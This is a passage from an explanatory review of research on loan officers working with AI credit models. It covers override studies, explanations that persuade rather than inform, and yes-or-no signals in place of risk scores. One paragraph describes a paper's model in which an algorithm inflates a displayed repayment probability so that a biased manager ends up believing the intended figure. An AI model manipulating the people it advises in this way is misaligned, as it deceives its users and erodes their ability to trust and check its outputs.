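The comparisons between loans are more informative, but they cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. If an officer discovered a large unpaid tax bill and turned the applicant down, that application would be missing from the data. Liu expects this to exaggerate the value of soft information, because officers approve people they have heard good things about. The harm from personal ties and sales pressure may be understated, and the direction of the error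 for aversion is unclear. He suggests that the company count the applications that the AI approved and officers rejected. Below 5%, the concern would be small, but at 20 or 30% the comparisons would need stronger caveats.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other assumptions about interest rates, drawings and profit. Four of the twelve features remained statistically significant throughout: explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flows, remote customer officers, sales pressure, and borrowers with loans elsewhere. In one version, one of the four was significant only at the 10% level.

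### People against machines in car lending

The Chinese data cannot replace a randomized experiment like the one described in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021). One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The comparison uses real decisions by both the system and the underwriters, but the underwriters decided without the system's advice.

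The machine charged slightly more interest than people did, and its loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. The version of *Rise of the Machines* published in 2025 reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones.

Part of the gap came from incentives. Lenders bid against each other for the loans that car dealers arrange, and this lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win the business therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under the limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. Just under the limit, the machine's profit advantage grew from 2.7 percentage points to 7.5, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower. Studies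 of the two lenders used quite different methods, and both found that pressure to win business made human decisions worse. I think sales pressure is the best-supported cause of bad overrides here.

### Was it distrust?

Chen and colleagues attribute the largest effect in the Chinese study to algorithm aversion, but they never observed an officer's attitude to the AI. They reason that a model handles complicated borrowers better than a person, that the officers' screen flags anyone with loans elsewhere, and that an officer who still makes large changes must distrust the AI. The car-loan experiment suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the Chinese officers may just find these borrowers hard to judge. Underwriters in that experiment also did worse on complex loans, although they had no AI recommendation to distrust.

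Requests for documents are an even weaker sign of distrust, because an officer who asks for bank statements that the AI has already processed may be doing the checking that a bank wants from a human in the loop. These officers also recorded less soft information, and the effect of their requests is no longer significant when the researchers consider all twelve features together.

Some officers probably did distrust the AI. One told the researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that officers might also change recommendations to show that the company still needs them. Another reason, according to research described in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), is that people's working conditions can prevent them from ever learning whether the machine decides better. An officer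 in Zhejiang sees how a loan performs on the terms she set, but can't see how it would have performed on the terms the AI recommended.

The evidence on fatigue has a similar problem. The officers start at eight, so those approving loans at ten in the morning are more likely to be hurried than exhausted. It is also unclear whether they make poor changes or stop making useful ones and accept the AI's terms. Either could explain why their contribution falls in the busy hours by 0.23% of the amount lent, which is about the size of their whole average contribution.

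### Paying officers for loan quality

Until mid-2024, the lender paid its officers a negotiated salary and a bonus, without explicitly considering how their loans turned out. From 1 July 2024, it evaluated them on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each. The table lists the features whose effects changed most, with effects in yuan per 100,000 lent.

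| Feature of the loan | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments discuss business prospects | +22 | +466 |
| Comments mention family support | +204 | +787 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1,569 | −306 |
| Customer officer in a remote province | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer requested processed documents | −353 | −737 |
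| Approval in the busy hours | −1 | −603 |
| Approval around a holiday | −221 | −846 |

Once their pay depended more on loan quality, officers made better use of soft information, and their personal ties did less harm. But sales pressure did more harm, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation. The effects that Chen and colleagues attribute to aversion and fatigue also grew, although the change around holidays could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that officers relied less on the AI after the pay change.

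That is plausible if people feel safer answering for their own judgment than for a machine's. *Algorithm Augmented Work* reports that the most experienced workers in another setting rejected an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for what might go wrong if they took it. But in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues found that among almost 1,500 people estimating prices, those with financial incentives relied on algorithmic advice more than those on fixed pay. This finding may not apply to loan officers, since a price estimate takes only minutes and a bad loan can stay on an officer's record for a year.

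The company changed the rule for all its officers at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan department from the department that brings in applications. The same executive had overseen both, so the separation could by itself have reduced the pressure to approve weak borrowers. The second half of the year also contains fewer loans than the first, 7,115 compared with 11,375, probably in part because the researchers dropped loans with drawings that had not yet fallen due. Some of the differences between the two halves may therefore reflect which loans finished early.

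Paying people directly for independent work creates a different problem, because some of them fake it. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), offering participants a bonus for solving cases themselves cut their reliance on AI advice by about three quarters. But some chose to solve a case themselves, then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. A bank that counted overrides as proof of careful review would encourage similar faking.

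### When managers punish a good override

Managers can also push staff towards automation bias. In a laboratory experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, participants chose whether to follow an AI recommendation or their own judgment, and other participants, acting as managers, decided their bonuses. Some managers could see all the recommendations, and others saw one or none. According to ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the recommendation, even when this led to a better result. Decision-makers responded by following advice they had reason to think was wrong.

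A laboratory experiment can't establish the press release's conclusion that many organizations rely too much on AI, but the incentive the release describes is easy to recognize in a bank. If a loan defaults, an officer who followed the AI can point to its recommendation, while one who overrode it has to defend the decision alone. The penalties were especially likely when the decision ended badly, according to *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research. Even a sensible override can end badly, since some good borrowers default.

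The researchers recommend giving managers better ways to judge the reasoning behind an override, so that they do not have to rely on the result alone. The Zhejiang lender already has much of what this would require, because its officers write down their reasons before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay.

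## A microloan experiment on when evaluators should disagree

Chen and colleagues could tell from the Zhejiang lender's records which kinds of override tend to lose money, but not whether a particular override was wise. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu looked for a sign that staff could use to judge this while making a decision. They ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm judged loan applications together. There were four settings. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they either were or weren't shown the factors that weighed most in the algorithm's recommendation.

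Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four settings. This is unusual given the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The algorithm was already highly accurate, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, and following it was usually sensible. The gain came from the fairly small number of cases in which an evaluator corrected the algorithm's errors.

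ASU News introduces the experiment by saying it encouraged loan officers to question the AI. Lu instead describes a change to what evaluators could see, and attributes the gain to their noticing inconsistencies rather than to scepticism. Simply telling bank staff to challenge the model more often would therefore be a different intervention from the one tested.

### Why more disagreement stopped helping

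Wang and colleagues found that disagreement strongly affected the value of working together, but the effect was not steady. Past a certain point, more disagreement made decisions worse.

The arithmetic of overrides makes such a curve likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, as in the earlier example, and that evaluators start by overriding the recommendations they doubt most.

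| Overrides | Errors repaired | Errors created | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| First 40 | 30 | 10 | 92% |
| Next 40 | 20 | 20 | 92% |
| Next 100 | 20 | 80 | 86% |

Evaluators who stop after 40 overrides add two percentage points. Those who continue to 180 catch 70 of the model's 100 errors but leave the lender worse off than if they had made no overrides.

Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of judging applicants differed from the algorithm's, but this difference did not improve the joint decisions. An evaluator who puts more weight on occupation than the model does will override it more often, but she may be no more likely to be right when she does. A bank that finds staff who think differently from its model therefore also needs to give them a way to tell which of their disagreements to act on.

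### Reasons that contradict each other

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when its stated reasons seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case, which Wang and colleagues call *algorithm self-contradiction*. Those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision.

In an invented example of how this could work, a shopkeeper applies for a small loan and the AI recommends rejecting her. The screen lists the factors that mattered most. "Two months at current address" counts heavily against her, while "nine years of utility bills paid at current address" counts slightly in her favour. These can't both be true, so the evaluator searches the file and finds that the city renumbered the street two months ago, which the system recorded as a move. Because the main reason for the rejection was wrong, the evaluator approves the loan and can write down exactly why.

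Without the reasons, she would have seen only "reject" and had no particular cause to look at the address. If the reasons had been several missed payments and a large debt, both confirmed by the file, she would have had no cause to override. According to Lu, showing the reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, but did not make them disagree much more often.

Opposing factors don't always contradict each other. For example, a high income lowers a borrower's estimated risk and a high debt raises it, and many borrowers have both. An evaluator who treated every mixed list of factors as a sign of error would soon fall into the bottom row of the table.

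The reasons on the screen can also be unreliable when the recommendation is fine. Lenders often produce them with a separate method that estimates afterward how much each input contributed to the result. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a survey in which people compared two such methods' explanations of the same prediction and said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can differ even when the data and the model stay the same. An apparent contradiction may come from the explanation method rather than a mistake about the borrower. Before telling staff to act on contradictions, a bank would need to check on past loans that its own model is wrong more often when they appear.

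### Fewer good borrowers turned away

Lu says that the evaluators' disagreements reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals, but gave ASU News no figures for either. The improvement came from evaluators changing particular decisions where their judgment conflicted with the algorithm's, not from a general loosening of standards.

The size of these changes matters a great deal, because a change can be real without being statistically significant. Suppose again that a default costs five times as much as a lost good customer. If overrides bring in 12 more borrowers who repay and 3 more who default, the lender gains 12 units and loses 15, yet three extra defaults could easily be too few to distinguish from chance. The change would still benefit the 12 applicants who got loans they deserved, and Lu presents it mainly as a gain in fairness.

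To repeat the measurement, a bank could have evaluators judge old applications whose outcomes it already knows, although these would mostly be ones it had approved. Alternatively, it could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally reject.

### Reasons need a full file

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang (2025), report a closely related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether the evaluators worked with the machine, and whether they saw its explanations. Neither extensive information nor explanations alone enabled evaluators to improve on the machine's decisions. When evaluators had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine deciding alone.

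The shopkeeper's loan suggests why evaluators might need both the reasons and a thick file. An evaluator with the reasons but a thin file could see that the two statements about the address conflicted, but not which was wrong. Without the reasons, an evaluator with a thick file might miss the note about the renumbered street among hundreds of other entries. Lu and Zhang similarly argue that the combination prompted evaluators to rethink the case, and that they connected newly visible facts with others that had been overlooked and could correct the machine's mistake.

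Any lender can lower its default rate by rejecting more people, so a lower rate alone can be misleading. But Lu and Zhang also report that the rethinking made predictions more accurate and narrowed the gaps between men and women, which rejecting more people would not obviously do. The two papers share two authors and vary nearly the same things, so they support each other less than they may seem to. They are still some of the best evidence available on explanations in lending, because the experiments used lenders' own evaluators rather than volunteers.

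They also bear on a choice banks are making now. FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in mid-2026 and found that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports the survey, which the software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored. If staff review the AI's recommendations, those executives should compare the accuracy of the final decisions. Switching to a model that is one percentage point more accurate but gives no reasons could leave the bank worse off if staff had been using the old model's reasons to correct errors in 2% of cases.

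### Explanations that only persuade

In simulated loan tasks, explanations have often made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested several ways of presenting explainable AI (XAI) on 306 online participants. Each participant judged ten loan applications from eleven facts about the applicant, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

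One group saw the advice without any explanation. Another could explore the advice on a dashboard with five tools, which showed, for example, how much each fact had contributed and what change would have reversed the result. Two groups got the same material through a scripted chatbot, which in one group also steered people back to the facts they had said mattered to them. The last group could ask questions in their own words, using a chatbot built on GPT-4.

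| What participants saw with the advice | Agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
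| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. People who saw explanations tended to give up more of their wrong answers, and they clearly gave up more of their right ones. With the GPT-4 chatbot, people who first judged an application correctly and then received wrong advice kept their correct answer only about one time in nine. Each participant saw three wrong recommendations, so the percentages are rough, but the drop from 57% is too large to dismiss. People also took nearly three times as long with the chatbot.

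He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 group's results fit this well, because the facts these participants named as most important matched those the model actually weighted most less closely than did the facts named by the other groups given explanations. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the rest of the experiment, so the result should be replicated. Today's language models are much more fluent than GPT-4, and if fluency persuades people, a chatbot that explains credit decisions to loan officers could be worse than no chatbot.

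The effect doesn't depend on chatbots. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people without lending expertise followed wrong advice on loans 62.0% of the time when they saw no explanation. The figure was almost the same (62.5%) when they saw which facts had mattered, but it rose to 70.9% when the explanation was a prediction of how the loan would turn out. A predicted outcome gives a reader nothing to verify and is closer to the same advice repeated with more detail. It may still persuade people simply because it is presented as an explanation. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites earlier research by Koehler, who found that presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

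Some of the evidence for persuasion is weaker than the headlines about it. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% after seeing only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

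A bare probability is also risky because people believe it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 online participants eight loan applications with different kinds of AI support. The odds that participants agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. But the confidence figure was misleading on these eight loans, where Cau and Spano had deliberately included many AI errors. The AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

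### Something to check the reasons against

The microloan evaluators used explanations to find errors, while most of the online participants seem to have used them as a reason to agree. Experience may explain part of the difference, since the evaluators judged loans for a living, but I think it mattered more whether people had anything to check the explanation against. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had the same eleven facts as the model. If the explanation listed credit history as the most important factor, they could confirm that the applicant had a credit history, but not find out whether the entry was out of date or had an innocent cause.

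In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and sometimes drew its explanation on the maze. Explanations could reduce the tendency to follow wrong answers in that setting. However, a loan officer cannot check a credit score the way anyone can check a highlighted route, by tracing it. People also followed fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. People check more when they stand to lose something by making a mistake, but in most online experiments they stand to lose little.

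The form of the explanation may matter too. Cau and Spano compared four kinds. The usual method, showing how much each fact had contributed, did not meet their threshold for an improvement in accuracy. *Counterfactual* explanations, which show how the application would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, looked better in an exploratory analysis, even though participants found them harder to understand. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right, but their coefficients seem to support a more favourable reading. The gain of 0.87 (on the logarithmic scale of their model) appears to apply where the AI was wrong, and an adjustment of −0.84 almost cancels it where the AI was right. On that reading, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice and made little difference when the advice was good, which is what a bank would want. This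 is one unplanned result on eight loans, so it would need a proper test before it could justify redesigning a screen.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that bad explanations can also cause distrust, leading people to reject good recommendations because the reasons given are too complicated or do not reflect what the model actually did. A lender that finds its explanations are making staff trust the model too much or too little might do better to show them less, for example by simplifying the risk score itself.

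### Choosing not to see the reasons

All of this assumes that staff look at the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), many people preferred not to. Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had online participants act as loan officers and decide how a private American lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. He planned for 2,500 people in the main experiment, according to the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). The participants considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated low risk and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see the risk ratings when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had arrived at them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

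Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was widest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones, such as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.

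Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A participant who learns that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman must either give up some expected profit or knowingly profit from discrimination, and skipping the explanation avoids that choice. People who did see such an explanation became 7.4 points more likely to depart from the AI's recommendation and treat the two borrowers equally, which supports his interpretation. Still, the repayment bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. Many people on a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, perhaps because they couldn't be bothered to read it.

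A bank can show the reasons on every screen automatically, but it can't make staff read them. The Zhejiang lender's officers worked under sales pressure, and a loan officer with a target to meet has a motive similar to that of Chan's participants to avoid looking closely at why the model rated an applicant favourably.

Chan's second experiment set fairness aside and found another obstacle, which matters most for staff with soft information. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had rated the loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. Chan then told them for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

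This news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high rating, the rating was probably too harsh, but if something else had caused it, the certificate was no reason to ignore the rating. Someone who knows about the certificate but not the model's reasons can't tell which is true. A loan officer who has just heard a borrower explain an odd cash flow is in the same position. Yet after hearing about the certificate, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation, as if they now knew enough. The amount rose by 23.7% only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step.

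## Showing loan staff a yes-or-no signal instead of a risk score

A bank can show staff less information by replacing the risk score with a message that the applicant is above or below some threshold. American mortgage lenders already use a similar system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, run automated systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) worked out where to set such a threshold and tested the answer on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors in a simulated task. Staff made better decisions with a yes-or-no signal at the right threshold than with the full score.

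This improvement is odd, because the score contains all the information in the signal. Anyone who knows that an applicant scored 63% also knows that the applicant scored above 50%, and could ignore the rest. Extra information never makes decisions worse on average for a person who handles evidence perfectly, so the signal must help because people misuse scores.

### How a vaguer message can correct a decision

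In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, a loan specialist forms a private impression of the applicant, *r*, and the AI produces a score, *s*. Here both are probabilities of repayment. The specialist sees the score, or some message based on it, and approves or refuses the loan. If a good loan earns *g* and a bad one loses *c*, approving pays when the chance of repayment *p* satisfies

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

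which means that *p* must be greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). When the two amounts are equal, the specialist should approve anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying.

The model compares her with an imaginary decider who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. For each piece of evidence, this decider takes the prior odds of repayment and multiplies them by how many times more common that evidence is among people who repay than among people who default.

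A specialist might assess a shop assistant who has been in his job for four months. Two thirds of all applicants repay, so the odds of repayment start at 2 to 1. If such a short time in a job is three times as common among people who default as among those who repay, the odds fall to 2 to 3, and the specialist's impression is a 40% chance of repayment.

The AI gives the shop assistant a score of 60%, which already reflects the four months and everything else in the file. The benchmark decider therefore leaves the score at 60% and approves the loan. The specialist counts the four months again, dividing the AI's odds of 3 to 2 by three to get 1 to 2 (33%), and refuses. She would make the same mistake at any score between 50% and 75%, a range that Dreyfuss and Hoong call a *disagreement region*.

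Now she sees only "above 50%". If applicants above 50% repay 80% of the time on average, she starts from odds of 4 to 1, divides by three to get 4 to 3 (57%), and approves. Grouping the shop assistant with stronger applicants offsets the double-counting. This doesn't deceive her, because she knows the threshold and what the message means.

Below the threshold, the grouping has the opposite effect. The table adds an applicant whom the specialist judges too generously and another for whom the signal does harm. Applicants below 50% are assumed to repay 30% of the time on average.

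| Evidence that the specialist counts twice | AI score | Benchmark decider | Specialist with the score | Specialist with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as common among defaulters | 60% | Approves | Refuses (33%) | Approves (57%) |
| 2 times as common among repayers | 40% | Refuses | Approves (57%) | Refuses (46%) |
| 5 times as common among defaulters | 95% | Approves | Approves (79%) | Refuses (44%) |

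In the last row, the score was enough to overcome her bad impression, but the vaguer yes-or-no signal isn't. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how many applicants of each kind there are. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a bank knew a biased specialist's impression of an applicant, it could always find a threshold for the signal that works better than showing her the score. But a bank normally has to pick one threshold without knowing anyone's impressions, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

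The model also allows for errors other than double-counting, such as the specialist giving the AI too little or too much weight. Its main requirement is that a higher score never makes her less willing to approve, so a bank would not have to identify its staff's exact bias before choosing a threshold.

A less honest method would be to change the score itself. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a loan manager who underweights high probabilities and treats an 80% chance of repayment as 67%. An algorithm that had learned this habit could show him 94% so that he believes 80%. In the paper's model, once the manager realizes this, the algorithm can only communicate a range that contains the right answer. The bank would then be sending a coarse message anyway, and it would probably have lost its staff's trust.

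### Where the threshold should go

The best threshold is approximately the score at which someone with only the AI's information would approve the loan. Moving the threshold changes the recommendation for applicants close to it. It also changes how persuasive each recommendation is, because "above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%". If this second effect is small, the best threshold is the one that gives the right recommendation to staff who will follow it. If the applicants for whom staff follow the recommendation are also much like the rest, the right recommendation is the one the AI's information supports.

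The approximation fails when a small change in the threshold would change whether many staff follow the signal. Staff who give the AI very little weight may not be persuaded by "above 50%", and a higher threshold could work better for them even though it recommends refusing some good borrowers. The approximation also fails when the applicants on whom staff follow the signal differ from others with the same scores. For example, if officers use real knowledge to approve the best applicants below the threshold, the remaining applicants below it are riskier than their scores suggest.

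The 50% figure also depends on the costs. At the five-to-one costs used earlier, the threshold would be 5/6, or about 83%. A bank with those costs that copied the 50% threshold would recommend many loans that lose money on average.

### Fifty applications each

Dreyfuss and Hoong ran the experiment in October and early November 2024. The participants had an average of 12 years' experience in lending, though only about a third had worked at a bank or credit union. They judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational consumer lender. Each application showed only the loan size, the yearly payment, three outside credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and months in the job. Home Credit had made all of these loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time, but the sample included nobody the lender had turned down.

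After ten practice decisions, each participant judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy and the share of applicants who repaid. The researchers had trained the AI on data from 300,000 Home Credit applicants, and it had access to everything on the participants' screens.

| What staff saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
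|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | *66%* |
| *For comparison: following the AI every time* | *82%* |

The signal with a 50% threshold raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the full score and 6 points over no AI. Decisions with it took 42.6 seconds on average, about 7% less than with the full score. The signals with 30% and 70% thresholds were just as simple, but staff who saw them did about as well as with no AI. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, and a bank that chooses the threshold badly could lose the benefit of a good model.

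The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications in each condition, the advantage over the full score fell to 2.9 points. Among the about two thirds of participants recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant. The advantage over no AI remained in both analyses.

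### Staff who trusted their own reading too much

In this experiment, the best policy was to approve every applicant the AI scored above 50% and refuse the rest, because staff knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Staff did not come close to following this policy. When they saw the full score, they gave far too much weight to their own impression. When they saw the 50% signal, they tended to follow the AI if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and to overrule it if their estimate was outside that range.

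So the signal helped undecided staff. When their own estimate was between 34% and 66%, accuracy was 73% with the signal and 66% with the score. When it was 33% or lower, accuracy was 58% or 59% whatever they saw, and they refused many people who would have repaid.

The difference between showing the signal and showing the full score was largest when the AI was uncertain. For applicants with scores from 34% to 66%, staff were right 66% of the time with the signal, 58% with the full score and 61% with no AI. They wrongly refused 26% of these applications with the full score, compared with 15% with the signal. A score of 58% apparently does little to persuade staff who are leaning towards refusal, while "above 50%" at least indicates which way to decide.

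Staff did slightly worse here with the score than without it, which is surprising and may be chance given the number of cases. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen. In its model, AI advice helps by adding information and harms when people treat evidence they share with the AI as if it were independent. When the overlap in evidence is moderate, only a strong AI improves the person's decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. When the overlap is very large, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

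Staff can give the AI too little weight without distrusting it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI's help and also made too little use of its assessments. They judged the AI's reliability about right but overrated their own. If loan officers are similar, telling them again how accurate the model is would probably achieve little. They would need to see how often their own impressions are wrong.

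### Who gained most

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 50% signal improved men's results by 9.5 points over no AI, and women's by only 2.6. They also write that men and women did equally well without AI, but the simple averages in their appendix are 65% for men and 70% for women. Both reached about 75% with the signal, so men may have gained more mostly because they started lower. Compared with the full score, the signal helped men more after adjustment for the applications, but it helped women more in the simple averages.

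Compared with working without AI, people with less experience gained 7.2 points, while those with more experience gained 3.7. The gain was also larger for people who thought they had little to add to the AI (7.4 points) than for those who thought they had more to add (4.2 points). Both patterns are plausible, but neither difference is statistically significant.

A test unrelated to lending distinguished between people better. Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector flagged it, and again after an equally accurate AI flagged it. The 36 people who gave the AI's verdict the most weight relative to the inspector's did about as well with the full score as with the 50% signal. The other 113 did about 4 points better with the signal. This fits the theory, since people who already listen to the AI have less error to correct. The experiment couldn't show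 whether a signal also restrains people who rely on an AI too much, because over-reliance wasn't possible in this setup.

When participants could choose what to see for their last decisions, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the signal were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus to have it. But many of them preferred a threshold above 50%, where the signal worked less well. A bank could reasonably let staff choose the format, but it should set the threshold itself.

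### A threshold for each person

If people misjudge scores in different ways, one threshold won't suit everybody. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to estimate each participant's habits and predict how that person would decide on 1,000 new applications. Because each participant had made only ten decisions per condition, the model also drew on the group's pattern. Based on these predictions, 55% of participants would keep the 50% threshold, 30% would switch to the 70% signal and 15% to the 30% signal. The predicted average gain was another 2.5 points.

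Personal thresholds had not yet been shown to improve decisions. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment to test whether they do. It would involve 200 to 300 loan staff, half of whom would get personal thresholds. The registration lists no results, and Dreyfuss's later summary of the original paper does not mention personal thresholds.

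Personal thresholds would also be awkward to defend. An applicant with a score of 60% would appear as a "yes" to an officer with a 50% threshold and as a "no" to a colleague with a 70% threshold. These thresholds are meant to make the two officers' decisions more alike, and they might work on average. But a customer who learned that the bank had shown different recommendations about the same file would be entitled to an explanation, and an officer's known stubbornness would not be a good reason for the difference.

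### When staff know something the AI doesn't

The experiment's main limit is that staff would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI, 8 percentage points better than their best result with its help. The signal worked by getting them to override the AI less often. Unless the bank must have a person decide, these results support automating the decision rather than improving how the AI's output is shown to staff.

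The yes-or-no signal corrected the specialist's mistake in the first version of the example, but it can cause one when an officer has soft information. Suppose she talks to the shop assistant and learns that his employer is about to close the shop, which the AI does not know. If news like this is three times as common among people who default, she should divide the AI's odds by three, because the AI has not already counted this news. From a score of 60%, she correctly arrives at 33% and refuses the loan. Had she seen only "above 50%", she would have arrived at 57% and approved a bad loan.

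She needs the score because she has to weigh new information against the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. The same news about an applicant with a score of 95% would lower that chance to about 86%, and she should still approve. A yes-or-no signal makes these two applicants look identical. This could be expensive at a lender like the one in Zhejiang, where Chen and colleagues found that officers' explanations of odd cash flows made their changes more profitable.

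Braghieri (2026) states in *Paternalistic Information Design* that grouping information produces the best possible decisions only if the groups are *safe*, meaning people choose the right action despite their bias, and *lossless*, meaning the grouping discards no useful information. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the 50% signal was lossless because the right decision depended only on whether the score was above or below 50%. It wasn't entirely safe, because staff still overruled it. The signal is no longer lossless once officers have useful knowledge of their own.

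People did add something in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which online participants judged whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When people had to make every decision, the full estimate worked best, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, did almost as well. The best arrangement overall let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate in those cases added almost nothing.

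The two experiments differed in their participants and tasks as well as in what people knew. Loan staff predicted repayment in one, and laypeople checked statements in the other. Still, the difference in knowledge is the one that theory would lead a bank to expect. The fact-checkers' contribution may not last as AI improves. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would leave the best joint arrangement only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

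A signal with three levels may be a sensible compromise for a lender unsure how much its officers know. An officer could tell a borderline applicant from a very strong one and would still get a clear recommendation on most files. Neither experiment tested this on loan staff. Dreyfuss and Hoong have said they are working on experiments where staff hold information the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant.

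### Faults that a yes or no conceals

An officer who sees only "above 50%" also has less chance of noticing that the model is broken. If a data fault took 15 points off every score, an applicant who should have 90% would get 75% and still be a "yes", but one who should have 60% would get 45% and become a "no" that looks like any other. An officer who saw the scores might wonder why long-standing customers with spotless records had all dropped into the seventies. Small scoring errors like those at the Allegheny County hotline would rarely change a yes-or-no signal.

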